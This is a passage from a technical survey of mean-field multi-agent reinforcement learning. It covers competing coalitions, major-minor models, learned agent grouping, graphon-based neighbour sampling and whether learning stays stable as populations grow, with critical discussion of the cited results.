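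Fujii proved that, under suitable conditions, equilibria exist in all three of his cases and give approximate Nash equilibria for large finite populations. The conditions are stricter when some populations cooperate. A single selfish driver's effect on traffic vanishes as the number of drivers grows to infinity, but a firm that changes its common policy can shift as much as half of all traffic, however many drivers it has.

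### Games between cooperating groups

The third row of the table is a small mean-field type game, in which a planner for each population, or coalition, competes with the other planners. In equilibrium, no planner gains by deviating, but individual members may still want to defect. For example, a driver on road A could save a third of a unit by moving to road B.

Bensoussan and colleagues found that one set of equations along the equilibrium path is enough to describe a mean-field game, or populations under a single planner, but not competing coalitions. Each planner's policy reacts to both coalitions' distributions, so a planner who considers deviating must know how the rival would respond to distributions that never arise in equilibrium. The solution therefore needs "master equations", which define each coalition's value for every possible pair of distributions.

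*Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* contains a bound for finite coalitions. If everyone follows the equilibrium policies of the infinite game, no coalition can gain more than

$$C\,\max_i\frac{|S^i|\sqrt{|A^i|}}{\sqrt{N_i}}$$

by deviating, where coalition $i$ has $N_i$ agents with $|S^i|$ states and $|A^i|$ actions each. The smallest coalition usually sets the accuracy. If 10,000 agents face 100 with the same states and actions, the bound is the one for 100. The theorem also requires $\gamma(1+L_\pi+L_p)<1$, where $L_\pi$ and $L_p$ cap how strongly policies and transitions respond to the distributions. At $\gamma=0.9$ their sum must stay below 0.11, so the guarantee only covers coalitions that influence each other weakly.

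The paper's table-based method runs Nash Q-learning between the planners on a grid of distributions. In its deep method, each planner has an actor network that takes all the coalitions' distributions as input and outputs a full policy for its own members, and a critic network that estimates the coalition's total reward. Random noise on the actor's output provides exploration, and both networks train on stored transitions. The deep method needs neither the grid nor the stage-game equilibria, but it has no convergence proof.

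In one test, two coalitions had to spread out over four connected rooms of 25 cells each while avoiding each other. Each planner's network took both coalitions' distributions as input, 200 numbers in total. These planners reached lower exploitability than a baseline that used the same algorithm but showed each planner only its own coalition's distribution. Across four games, the average improvement over the baselines was at least 30%. The exploitability figures come from best responses also trained by deep learning, which may miss some of the possible gain, so the true values may be higher.

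### When one policy per cluster is optimal

Most of this work assumes that all members of a type follow the same policy. Braun, Sanjari and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams*, asked when this assumption does not worsen performance. The agents form $M$ clusters and minimise a common cost. Agents in a cluster have the same dynamics and interact with others only through each cluster's distribution of states.

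For a finite population, it has been proved that a central controller that sees every agent's state and history can do no better than one that sees only the clusters' distributions. It has also been proved that for any joint policy there is an equally good one that treats the members of each cluster interchangeably, because the controller can randomly shuffle who does what within a cluster.

However, interchangeable agents need not act independently. Suppose two identical agents stand outside a room and the cost is the distance between the share of agents inside and one half. A controller can toss a coin to decide which agent enters, which makes the cost zero. If the agents instead choose independently using the same policy, the best policy is to enter with probability ½, and the average cost is 0.25. With independent choices, the average cost falls to about 0.04 for 100 agents and about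 0.004 for 10,000.

Braun and colleagues proved that this loss vanishes in general. They used a version of de Finetti's theorem, by which an infinite sequence of interchangeable random quantities behaves like independent draws from one distribution, which may itself be random. An infinite population always has an optimal solution in which all members of a cluster use the same policy and act independently, each seeing only its own state and the clusters' predicted distributions. These policies approach optimality in finite populations as the number of agents grows.

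The result depends on a common cost that adds up the average cost of each cluster, so each agent in a cluster of ten carries 1,000 times the weight of an agent in a cluster of 10,000. The proof also requires continuous dynamics and costs, and every cluster must keep a positive share of the population as the number of agents grows. This last condition rules out a single influential agent, such as a traffic light among thousands of cars, because its share shrinks to zero even though it remains influential.

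### A few large agents among many small ones

Major-minor models keep such agents separate. The many small, or minor, agents appear only as a distribution, and the large, or major, agent keeps its own state and action. Cui, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a cooperative version. With $x^0$ and $a^0$ for the major agent's state and action, and $\pi_t$ for the rule that the minor agents follow at time $t$, the minor agents' distribution moves according to

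$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_{x,a}\mu_t(x)\,\pi_t(a|x)\,P(x'|x,a,x^0_t,a^0_t,\mu_t)$$

and the major agent's next state depends on $x^0_t$, $a^0_t$ and $\mu_t$. All agents share one reward. The whole system is then a single-agent problem whose state is the pair $(x^0,\mu)$. Common noise is a special case, in which the major agent takes no actions.

Their algorithm, M3FPPO, trains on the finite population itself:

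1. One network reads the major agent's state and a histogram of the minor agents. It outputs the major agent's action and a rule for the minor agents.
2. Each minor agent draws its own action from the rule, given its own state.
3. Everyone acts, and the system produces one shared reward.
4. PPO updates the network as if there were a single agent.

This also eases credit assignment, because changing the rule that all minor agents follow affects a shared reward much more than one agent's action does. In continuous spaces the histogram usually has 49 bins, and all minor agents in a bin draw their actions from the same distribution. Cui and colleagues proved that the gradient for a finite population approaches the infinite-population gradient as the population grows.

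They tested the method on five tasks. In two-Gaussian, minor agents track a moving pattern of two clusters, and in Formation they keep a formation around a major agent that follows a target. In Beach they gather at a moving bar but avoid crowds. In Foraging, drones collect packages and unload them near a truck. In Potential, the minor agents create a force field that pushes the major agent to a target. The baselines were IPPO, which consists of independent PPO learners with shared parameters, and MAPPO, which adds a centralised critic. The table gives average returns with 20 minor agents, where higher is better:

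| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | M3FPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Gaussian | −43.9 | −26.0 | −22.2 |
| Formation | −51.1 | −101.1 | −63.9 |
| Beach | −350.3 | −342.9 | −303.5 |
| Foraging | 735.3 | 803.9 | 1,479.4 |
| Potential | −27.1 | −26.7 | −31.3 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that M3FPPO matches or outperforms the standard methods. It clearly wins in Foraging, scoring 84% more than MAPPO, and leads in two other tasks. But in Formation and Potential it trails the best baseline by more than the confidence intervals can explain. The baselines also used M3FPPO's training settings, including its large batches, which may not suit them. However, they learned from fewer simulated steps, because each step gave them one sample per agent, while M3FPPO got one in total.

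A variant that used A2C, an older policy-gradient algorithm, did worse than M3FPPO in all five tasks, so the choice of single-agent algorithm matters too. Cui and colleagues also ran their trained policies with 2 to 50 minor agents, and performance approached that of a population of 500 as the number rose. They compared M3FPPO with IPPO and MAPPO only at 20 minor agents, where standard methods often still work.

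## Can groups be learned, or replaced by degrees of similarity?

Fixed types help only if the designer knows them in advance and they don't change. In a battle, a soldier may lead an attack and fall back a minute later, so an initial label soon goes out of date. Some algorithms instead group agents during training and revise the groups as behaviour changes. Others replace groups with a separate weight for each neighbour.

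### Hierarchical Mean-Field

Hierarchical Mean-Field (HMF), a method from 2023, combines groups with weights. Yu, in *Hierarchical Mean-Field Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Multiagent Systems*, splits agent $k$'s Q-function into a local part and a part for its interaction with the group:

$$Q^k=Q^k_{\text{loc}}(x_k)+Q^k_{\text{mf}}(\mu,x_k),\qquad \mu=\sum_k\lambda_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is agent $k$'s observation and action, and $\mu$ is a weighted average of these over the group. The weights $\lambda_k$ come from an attention mechanism, a small network that scores how much each agent matters and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A predator next to the prey can then count for more than one farther away.

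The group's Q-function adds up its members' Q-functions with the same weights. Yu assumes that the reward from interaction is the sum of a term for the group and a term for the agent. The Taylor argument behind MF-Q then removes the individual deviations, which leaves

$$Q_{\text{grp}}=\sum_k\lambda_k\,Q^k_{\text{loc}}(x_k)+2\,Q_{\text{gmf}}(\mu)$$

Each group needs only one mean-field network, $Q_{\text{gmf}}$, instead of one for every agent. Training then works on two levels:

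1. At the bottom level, each group adjusts $Q_{\text{grp}}$ to predict the total reward of its members.
2. At the top level, the algorithm adds up $Q_{\text{gmf}}$ over all groups and adjusts the sum to predict the reward of the whole population. In competitive tasks, a single critic that takes every group's average replaces the sum.

The agents choose actions from their local parts alone, so after training they need no information about one another, whereas MF-Q agents need the mean action at every step.

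As printed, the objectives of the two levels conflict. Suppose there is one group and its future reward is worth 10. The top level pushes $Q_{\text{gmf}}$ towards 10, so the bottom level can reach 10 only if the local parts average −10. If better actions raised the reward to 12, the local parts would have to fall to −12, and agents that maximise them would avoid those actions. Training works anyway, perhaps because $\mu$ contains too little information about individual actions for the top level to fit its target closely. Yu also reports that the top level improves learning.

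The Taylor remainder grows with the distance between an agent and its group's average, so HMF can add a penalty proportional to $\sum_k(x_k-\mu)^2$. The penalty makes the average a better approximation by making the agents more alike, but this removes some of the variety that groups are meant to preserve.

A second version of HMF regroups the agents at the start of each episode by running k-means on their observations and actions. K-means assigns each agent to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. A penalty on the KL divergence between each agent's policy and its group's average past policy encourages newcomers to behave as the group already does.

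Yu tested both versions on two small tasks in the simulator that Lowe and colleagues used. In one, six agents had to cover six landmarks, and in the other, 20 pursuers chased an evader that moved twice as fast. Both versions reached higher rewards than MADDPG, which learned little, and somewhat higher rewards than VDN, which predicts the team's reward as a sum of individual values.

In MAgent's Battle, 200 agents fought 100 stronger enemies with twice their range of sight, movement and attack. Independent Q-learning and MF-Q improved faster at first but levelled off well below HMF, and HMF stayed ahead in tests with up to a thousand agents. However, HMF trains on rewards summed over a group, while each independent Q-learner trains on its own reward, so the comparison mixes the effect of grouping with the effect of sharing rewards.

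The Bar Game is more revealing. Each night, 100 agents decide whether to go to a bar, knowing only how many went the night before. Agents who go receive a reward of 1 if at most 60 go and −1 if more do. The best possible average reward is 0.6, which requires exactly 60 agents to go. HMF came close to this, and every baseline failed.

If all agents share one rule, their average payoff cannot reach 0.6. If everyone goes with the same probability, the average payoff is at most about 0.48, because random attendance sometimes exceeds 60. If selfish agents all randomise in equilibrium, they go so often that the bar is overcrowded half the time, and the average payoff is 0. Getting close to 0.6 requires some agents to go regularly while others stay at home. HMF allows this because each agent has its own local network.

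### Bi-level Mean Field

Attention is expensive in a large population if the algorithm computes a weight for every pair of agents. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-level Mean Field*, reduce this cost by using plain averages within groups and attention only between groups. Their method has three steps:

1. A variational autoencoder turns each agent's state, observation and action into a short code. This kind of network compresses its input into a probability distribution over codes, draws one at random, and learns to reconstruct the input from it. The random draw makes the codes less sensitive to small accidental differences. The codes must also help to predict the value of the next state, so agents whose actions have similar consequences should get similar codes.
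2. At fixed intervals, k-means sorts the agents into groups by their codes.
3. Agent $j$, in group $m$, receives the mean action $\tilde a_j$ of its neighbours in its own group and a weighted average of the other groups' mean actions, $\tilde a_m=\sum_{n\ne m}w_{mn}\tilde a_n$, where the attention weights add up to 1.

The Q-function is then $Q_j(s,a_j,\tilde a_j,\tilde a_m)$. With ten actions, the two averages contain 20 numbers regardless of the number of groups, while one mean action for each of eight types would require 80.

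The saving requires discarding some information. If two other groups have equal weights and one attacks while the other waits, the Q-function gives the same value whichever one is attacking. The paper's error bound, like MF-Q's, is a constant that does not shrink as the groups become more uniform.

The experiments used three tasks and four random seeds. In Firefighter, 50 agents put out fires in 50 houses. In Adversarial Pursuit, 25 agents chased 50 targets, with a reward of 1 for each tag and a penalty of 0.2 for each attempt. Battle had 64 agents on each side. The baselines were independent Q-learning, an ordinary actor-critic, MF-Q, MF-AC, and GAT-MF, an earlier method with an attention weight for each pair of agents.

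Bi-level Mean Field performed best in all three tasks, but only slightly better than GAT-MF in Firefighter. There it trained in 18,655 seconds, 31% less than GAT-MF's 27,162, and used 16% less memory. Grouping reduces the number of weights by far more than 31%, because fifty agents form 2,450 ordered pairs and a handful of groups form only a few dozen. Most of the training time must therefore go to work other than computing these weights, at least with fifty agents.

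Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also ran policies trained in Battle in larger fights without retraining. The table gives average rewards over three seeds, with the standard deviation for the best three methods:

| Agents | Q-learning | MF-Q | Actor-critic | MF-AC | Bi-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 187 | 174 | 306 ± 23 | 318 ± 29 | 397 ± 15 |
| 288 | 138 | 92 | 566 ± 182 | 551 ± 68 | 613 ± 170 |
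| 512 | 428 | 176 | 964 ± 373 | 1,019 ± 145 | 1,189 ± 348 |

The method clearly leads with 128 agents, earning 25% more than MF-AC, but in the larger fights the gaps are smaller than the variation between seeds. The test omits GAT-MF, so it does not show whether groups transfer to larger populations better than pairwise attention does. The actor-critic methods also beat the Q-learning ones, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found in 2018, so which base algorithm works better depends on the setup.

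One objection to mean-field methods is that agents respond to the previous step's actions. In an ablation, a version without this delay earned almost the same reward in Battle, 375 compared with 371, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

### Why regrouping disturbs learning

Regrouping agents during training adds to the non-stationarity that already comes from all agents learning at the same time. If an agent moves from a group in which 90% attack to one in which 10% do, its mean-action input falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Both groups' averages also shift, and the replay buffer still holds averages from the old groups. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so group 3 may consist of quite different agents after the next clustering. If each group has its own network, an agent that changes group switches policy at once, and its new network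 has to learn from an agent it has never controlled.

HMF limits the disturbance caused by agents joining a group by pulling them towards the group's past policy. Bi-level Mean Field regroups agents only at intervals, and its Q-function distinguishes only between an agent's own group and the rest, so the numbering of the groups need not matter. Newer methods use partial membership, inherited networks or a test for stability.

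**Partial membership.** *SCoUT* uses groups to decide who sends messages to whom. Every ten steps, it compares a description of each agent with a learned prototype of each group and gives the agent a share in every group. It adds random noise to the comparison so that training explores different groupings. The affinity between two agents is the sum, over groups, of the products of their shares. For example, if one agent has shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in two groups, its affinity is 0.62 with a second agent at 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.26 with a third at 0.1 and 0.9. All else being equal, the first agent is 2.4 times as likely to send its message to the second as to the third.

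An agent's shares in the groups can change gradually, so it doesn't have to switch abruptly from one group to another. The critic estimates one value per group and mixes these values according to each agent's shares, so it needs only ten outputs for 100 agents. To learn which messages help, the algorithm compares the recipient's predicted value with and without each message. After training, each agent runs its own policy without the grouping module or the critic.

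In Battle, the number of groups was the square root of the team size, rounded down, which gives 4 groups for 20 agents and 10 for 100. *SCoUT* won every test game with 20, 64, 81 and 100 agents on each side, and eliminated 95% to 99% of the enemy. ExpoComm, a method with a fixed pattern of communication, won no games with 20 agents on each side and 95% to 96% of games at the larger sizes. With 100 agents on each side, *SCoUT* took 39 steps to eliminate three quarters of the enemy, and ExpoComm took 160.

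Independent Q-learning won no games at any size, which is odd because the opponent was a pretrained independent Q-learner. The 4 million training steps were probably too few for that baseline. CommFormer, which uses attention for communication, also won no games, but it had completed only about half and a third of the planned training at the two largest sizes.

**Splitting and merging.** *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (Nooshi and He, 2025) trains agents to move shared bicycles between 106 square regions of New York. Large groups of agents share a network that extracts features, and smaller groups within them share a compact network that chooses actions. Each agent also has a short learned identity code, and a recurrent network encodes its recent observations, actions and rewards.

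If a small group's members differ too much, the algorithm splits the group in two, and both halves inherit the parent's network. It merges two small groups in the same large group if they have become similar enough, and keeps the network of the larger one. After a split, the agents therefore continue with the policy they already had. The time until the next regrouping, in episodes, is

$$\Delta=\left\lceil 8\,e^{-3(\bar D-0.02)}\right\rceil$$

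where $\bar D$ is a running average of how much the members of a group differ. With $\bar D=0.5$ the algorithm regroups every two episodes. The rule should make regrouping rare once the groups are stable, but $\bar D$ cannot fall below zero, so the gap never exceeds nine episodes with these settings.

On 1.2 million trips from January 2024, the method met 77.2% of bicycle requests. DyPS, which periodically regroups the agents and trains a network for each group, met 69.1%, and SePS, which groups them only once, met 64.8%. Separate networks for every agent met 51.2%, and a single network shared by all agents met 43.8%. Without splitting and merging, the method still met 75.1%, so most of its lead over DyPS comes from other parts of the design. Nooshi and He describe the results as preliminary and don't report variation between runs, so differences of one or two percentage points may be noise.

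*SIGMA* (Li, 2027) groups agents with similar observations, using a density-based method that looks for crowded regions and does not need the number of groups in advance. An agent far from all the others forms its own group. The algorithm tries several settings and scores each resulting grouping by how well it separates the groups, how many agents it leaves out, and whether the number of groups is reasonable. It replaces the old grouping only if the new one passes a stability test. The paper does not define this test, so readers cannot tell how much it contributes.

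Li's experiments used StarCraft teams of only five and eight agents, whose observations contained random noise. With the strongest noise, *SIGMA* won 66% of games with five agents and 94% with eight. QMIX, a standard cooperative method, won 12% and 16%, and HYGMA, another grouping method, won 0.25% and 24%. Each figure comes from a single training run. With eight agents, *SIGMA* won 94% of games at the strongest noise but 92% at half that level, which suggests that these figures vary by at least a few points by chance. The teams are far too small to show how grouping affects a large population.

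### How many groups, and do they mean anything?

The best number of groups generally grows with the population, but not in every task. In Yu's tests, two groups worked better than three with six agents, an intermediate number was best with 20, and more groups helped in the 200-agent battle. The number hardly mattered in the Bar Game. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that adding groups in Battle made little difference once there were enough.

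*SCoUT* includes the most systematic test, with 4, 6, 8 or 12 groups and regrouping every 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps. Eight groups, regrouped every ten steps, gave the best result both in Battle with 64 agents per side and in a chase with 40 pursuers. In Battle, four groups did worst at every interval. In the chase, several other settings came close to the best. A test at one army size cannot show that the best number of groups grows with the square root of army size, even though eight is the square root of 64. Each of the two sweeps took about four days, which explains why nobody repeated them at larger sizes.

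Dividing agents into groups can help by shrinking the problem even if the groups are arbitrary, so a fair test compares learned groups with random ones. Li replaced the learned groups with random groups of the same sizes. The random groups did worse than the learned ones but better than a single group, so part of the gain came from having groups at all. In Bi-level Mean Field, dropping the learned assignment slowed learning and lowered the final reward, as did replacing the variational autoencoder with an ordinary autoencoder.

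With 100 pursuers, removing the groups from *SCoUT* lowered the share of evaders caught from 88% to 41%. With 40 pursuers, the share fell from 93% to 10%. The change also removed the critic that depends on the groups, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

Messages between agents also give some evidence of what the groups correspond to. In *SCoUT*'s 100-a-side battles, 41% of messages stayed within a group, compared with 10% if ten equal groups were formed at random. But training pushed agents to send messages within their groups, so a high share was expected. The chance level would also be above 10% if the groups differed in size.

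Li measured how strongly noise shifted each agent's Q-values and found that the shifts were more correlated within groups than between them. With five agents, the average correlation was 0.31 within groups and 0.08 between them, and random groups showed no such gap. But *SIGMA* gives all members of a group the same summary as input, so noise that enters through one member reaches the others' Q-values, and the method itself produces some of the correlation. None of these tests compares the learned groups with roles known to exist. In the chases and battles of *SCoUT*, the groups mostly appear to consist of agents that are close together, and a designer could also form such groups by dividing up the map.

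### Weighting neighbours instead of grouping them

A weighted average needs no group boundaries, so agents never have to switch groups. Attention weights usually depend on how similar two agents' observations are. They can distinguish an attacker on the left from one on the right, which a plain mean action cannot. But agents need access to their neighbours' observations, and a neighbour with similar observations is not always important. Ma and colleagues found that attention mostly favoured nearby agents in Battle, because those agents saw similar things.

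Their alternative, causal mean-field Q-learning, asks how much an agent's policy would change if the mean action were replaced by one neighbour's action. With $\bar a$ for the mean action and $a^k$ for neighbour $k$'s action, the effect and the weight are

$$T_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s,\bar a)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot|s,a^k)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{T_k+\varepsilon}{\sum_j(T_j+\varepsilon)}$$

A large $\varepsilon$ makes the weights equal, which brings back MF-Q.

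Suppose nine neighbours wait and one attacks, and the agent advances with probability 0.8. It would advance with probability 0.85 if all the neighbours waited and 0.1 if they all attacked. The effect of each waiting neighbour is 0.009, and that of the attacker is 1.36. The attacker gets 89% of the weight with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 21% with $\varepsilon=1$, compared with 10% under equal weighting.

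The formula uses nothing about the neighbour except its action, so two neighbours that take the same action always get the same weight. The method therefore cannot tell the left-hand attacker from the right-hand one either. The agent's state, its policy and the plain mean action fully determine the weighted average, so it adds no information. Any gain must come from presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn from.

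One such advantage is that the weighted average changes less as the crowd grows. If ten more waiting neighbours arrive and the effects stay the same, the attacker's share of the plain average falls from 10% to 5%, but its weighted share falls only from 89% to 79%. This fits the tests in larger armies, where causal agents trained with 64 soldiers a side won nearly all their games against MF-Q agents trained with 100, and 32% of those against agents trained with 400. Attention-weighted agents transferred to larger armies only slightly better than MF-Q.

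Random weights did worse than the plain average, so weighting alone does not explain the gain from causal weights. When the population stays the same size, causal weights have only a small lead over attention weights. In a chase with 20 predators and 40 MF-Q prey, predators using causal weights earned 6.68 per step, compared with 6.05 for those using attention weights.

### Graphons

Attention and causal weights are learned during training, but the weights can instead be part of the model of the environment, in the form of a graphon. Each agent has a fixed position between 0 and 1, and the graphon is a symmetric function $W(x,y)$ that gives the strength of interaction, from 0 to 1, between agents at positions $x$ and $y$. For cars along a road, $W(x,y)=e^{-5|x-y|}$ would give a strength of 0.61 to two cars 0.1 apart and 0.08 to two cars 0.5 apart. Known types are a special case in which $W$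 is constant for each pair of types.

If agent $i$ has position $\alpha_i$, the population looks to it like

$$g_i(s)=\sum_{j\ne i}\bar w_{ij}\,\mathbf 1\{s_j=s\},\qquad \bar w_{ij}=\frac{W(\alpha_i,\alpha_j)}{\sum_{l\ne i}W(\alpha_i,\alpha_l)}$$

where $\mathbf 1\{s_j=s\}$ is 1 if agent $j$ is in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Every agent now has its own distribution, and computing it exactly takes a pass over all the others. Sampling reduces this cost, as it does for identical agents. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sample neighbours according to the strength of interaction. If a busy neighbour has a weight of 0.5 and two idle ones have 0.3 and 0.2, drawing neighbours with these probabilities picks the busy one half the time. A plain average over the sample then estimates the weighted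 average without further correction.

The algorithm first learns one table of Q-values for everyone and then uses it in the full population:

1. Set up a table with an entry for each combination of an agent's state, its action, and a histogram of the states and actions of $\kappa$ neighbours.
2. Fill in the table by the same repeated updates as in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, with outcomes drawn from a simulator of only $\kappa+1$ agents.
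3. In the full population, each agent draws $\kappa$ neighbours at every step, with probabilities $\bar w_{ij}$, and makes a histogram of their states.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the table, given its own state and this histogram.

The table includes neighbours' actions, which an agent cannot see in advance. The algorithm optimistically assumes the combination of actions with the highest value, but the neighbours choose for themselves and may act differently.

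The guarantee bounds how far the learned policy's total reward falls short of the best. With high probability, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt\kappa\,(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2L_P\,\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\ln2+|A|\ln\frac{20\,\tilde r\,|A|\,\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}}{2\kappa}}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $L_P\ge1$ bounds how strongly an agent's transitions depend on its neighbourhood. The gap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt\kappa$ and does not depend on the population size. The theorem also requires that rewards change by at most $2\tilde r$ times the change in the neighbourhood distribution.

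The experiment used 25 warehouse robots on a 5 × 5 grid in a unit square, each interacting equally with all robots within a distance of 0.3. A robot is idle, in transit or working, and its action is the state it wants to be in next. Working gives the highest reward, but both that reward and the chance of entering the working state fall as more neighbours work. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues trained policies with nine values of $\kappa$ from 1 to 24 and ran each policy 30 times. The average reward rose with $\kappa$ and was close to its final level by about $\kappa = 8$.

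The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful for this experiment. With $\gamma=0.95$ and a largest reward of 20, no robot can earn more than 400 in total, but the bound is above 16,000 at $\kappa=24$ and drops below 400 only at about 59,000 sampled neighbours. The reward also violates the theorem's condition. When few neighbours work, a working robot's reward falls by 100 for each unit of change in their share, while the condition allows at most 40. The theorem would hold with a larger constant, and the rate would stay the same.

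The test is also too small to show that sampling helps. On this grid, no robot has more than eight others within range, so a sample of 24 contains the same neighbours several times. Counting all eight would take less computation and be exact. Sampling should help when each agent interacts with hundreds of others. Graphons also describe this situation, since they are the limits of dense networks. The algorithm needs the graphon and a simulator in advance, and each agent's position stays fixed, so a graphon over warehouse positions becomes inaccurate once the robots move to other aisles.

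## Does learning become less stable as agents are added?

"Stable" has three meanings in work on large populations, and the computer-virus game shows how they differ:

- A population distribution is stable if it stays the same while everyone keeps to the same policy. A network with no infected computers meets this condition.
- Behaviour is stable if it returns to its old course after a small disturbance. The network with no infections fails this test when owners repair less than half the time, since one infected computer then starts an epidemic. The equilibrium with half the computers infected passes, because small deviations shrink there.
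- Learning is stable if the agents' policies stop changing.

Adding agents mainly threatens stability when each agent adjusts its own policy at the same time as all the others. A designer who computes an equilibrium can damp a best-response loop that oscillates, but agents that learn separately must rely on their own learning rules to avoid overreacting.

### More drivers, same learning rule

Suppose $N$ drivers choose every day between two equal roads, and the cost of a road is the number of drivers on it. Each driver takes the first road with probability $x$. In the evening, all of them find out what both roads cost, multiply the probability of each road by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{cost}}$, and rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If we ignore chance variation in the number of drivers, the next day's probability is

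$$x_{\text{next}}=\frac{x\,e^{-\eta Nx}}{x\,e^{-\eta Nx}+(1-x)\,e^{-\eta N(1-x)}}$$

This rule, known as multiplicative weights, does the same as online mirror descent in this game, except that every driver runs it separately. Near the even split, each day multiplies the distance from one half by $1-\eta N/2$. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so $\eta N$ must be below 4. With $\eta=0.05$, the even split stops attracting the drivers once there are more than 80 of them:

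| Drivers | Daily factor | Share on the first road in the long run | Average cost | Cost of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 70 | −0.75 | 50% | 35 | 35 |
| 100 | −1.5 | alternates between 14.5% and 85.5% | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | −4 | alternates between 0.7% and 99.3% | 197 | 100 |

When 51% of 100 drivers start on the first road, that road's share goes to 48.5%, 52.2%, 46.6% and 55.0% over the next four days. The drivers all react to the same small imbalance at once, and together they overcorrect.

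In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved that up to the threshold, the drivers always reach the even split. Above it, they end up alternating between two shares from almost any starting point. As the population grows, the average cost approaches twice that of an even split, which is the worst possible outcome, even though the game's only equilibrium is the best one.

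The drivers still use each road half the time on average, although they travel in congestion. Each day, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ falls by $2\eta N(x-\tfrac12)$. Because $x$ stays away from 0 and 1, this logarithm stays bounded, so the daily deviations from one half must cancel out in the long run.

The limit on $N$ exists because the cost of a road is the number of drivers on it, so each new driver can add to the others' costs. If the cost were the fraction of drivers on the road, as in the earlier mirror-descent example, the limit would be $\eta<4$ for any number of drivers. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, found a similar pattern among competing forecasters whose predictions change what they predict, such as hedge funds that move prices by trading on their forecasts. Learning converges if the learning rates are small enough. At any fixed rate, some of these systems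 become chaotic once the forecasters' total influence is large enough. Adding forecasters can cause chaos by raising that total, but need not if the newcomers only take over influence from others.

Drivers can also lower $\eta$ over time, but a large population then takes a long time to get below the threshold. If $\eta$ is $1/\sqrt t$ on day $t$, 1,000 drivers get below it only after 62,500 days. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if the population keeps growing as $\eta$ falls, the system may never get below the threshold.

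### Unequal roads and chaos

Now suppose that each driver adds $c_1$ to the cost of the first road and $c_2$ to the cost of the second. In equilibrium, a share $b=c_2/(c_1+c_2)$ of drivers takes the first road, and this equilibrium attracts nearby starting points as long as

$$\eta N(c_1+c_2)<\frac{2}{b(1-b)}$$

With $c_1=0.6$, $c_2=1.4$ and $\eta=0.05$, the equilibrium share is 70% and the limit is about 95 drivers, slightly more than for equal roads. In simulations by Chotibut and colleagues, as the population grows beyond the limit, the share first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and eventually stops repeating. They proved that every pair of unequal roads leads to chaos in a large enough population. They use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together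 and move apart again infinitely often. The long-run average share still equals the equilibrium share.

One possible remedy is to let drivers adapt their learning rates. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) studied such rules in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*. Each driver compares how the two roads have performed so far, then learns faster to explore if they look about equally good and more slowly if one is clearly better. The learning rate always stays between two positive limits.

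This does not prevent chaos, because the average difference between the roads tends to zero even while traffic swings wildly. The rate therefore settles at a constant, and the drivers behave much as they would with a fixed rate. The proof requires unequal roads and a high enough lower limit on the rate, so it does not cover drivers who can cut their rate as far as necessary. Starting points that lead to chaos may also be rare. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues show an example in which traffic can be chaotic or follow a regular cycle, depending on where the drivers start.

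### Random games with many players

Road games have a lot of structure, since everyone wants to avoid the crowd. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied games with almost no structure, drawing the payoffs at random and keeping them fixed while the players adapted. Depending on the game and the learning parameters, play settled at a single point or one of several points, cycled, or became chaotic. For games with very many actions, they calculated that the range of learning parameters leading to a stable point shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. They therefore suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

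This is the most general evidence that adding agents makes learning less stable, but it is weak evidence about the populations that mean-field methods address. Payoffs in a random game depend on exactly which player does what, which anonymity rules out. The road game shows that any number of anonymous players can converge if the stakes do not grow with the population.

### How much exploration guarantees convergence

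Hussain, Leonte, Piliouras and colleagues have studied how much exploration Q-learning needs to converge. Their agents repeatedly play the same game, with no changing state. Agent $k$ keeps one Q-value per action, moves each value a step towards what the action would have earned against the others' current policies, and chooses actions by softmax over these values with temperature $T_k$, the exploration rate. If the agents converge, they reach the regularised equilibrium described earlier, which game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium.

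Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, describe an earlier guarantee that enough exploration makes Q-learning converge in any game. The required amount grows with the number of agents. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, refined it for games in which each agent interacts only with its neighbours in a network. Learning converges to a single equilibrium if every agent $k$ has

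$$T_k>\delta_k\,|\mathcal N_k|$$

where $|\mathcal N_k|$ is its number of neighbours and $\delta_k$ is the most that one neighbour can change any of its rewards by switching action. When everyone interacts with everyone, $|\mathcal N_k|=N-1$, which gives the growth with $N$ again.

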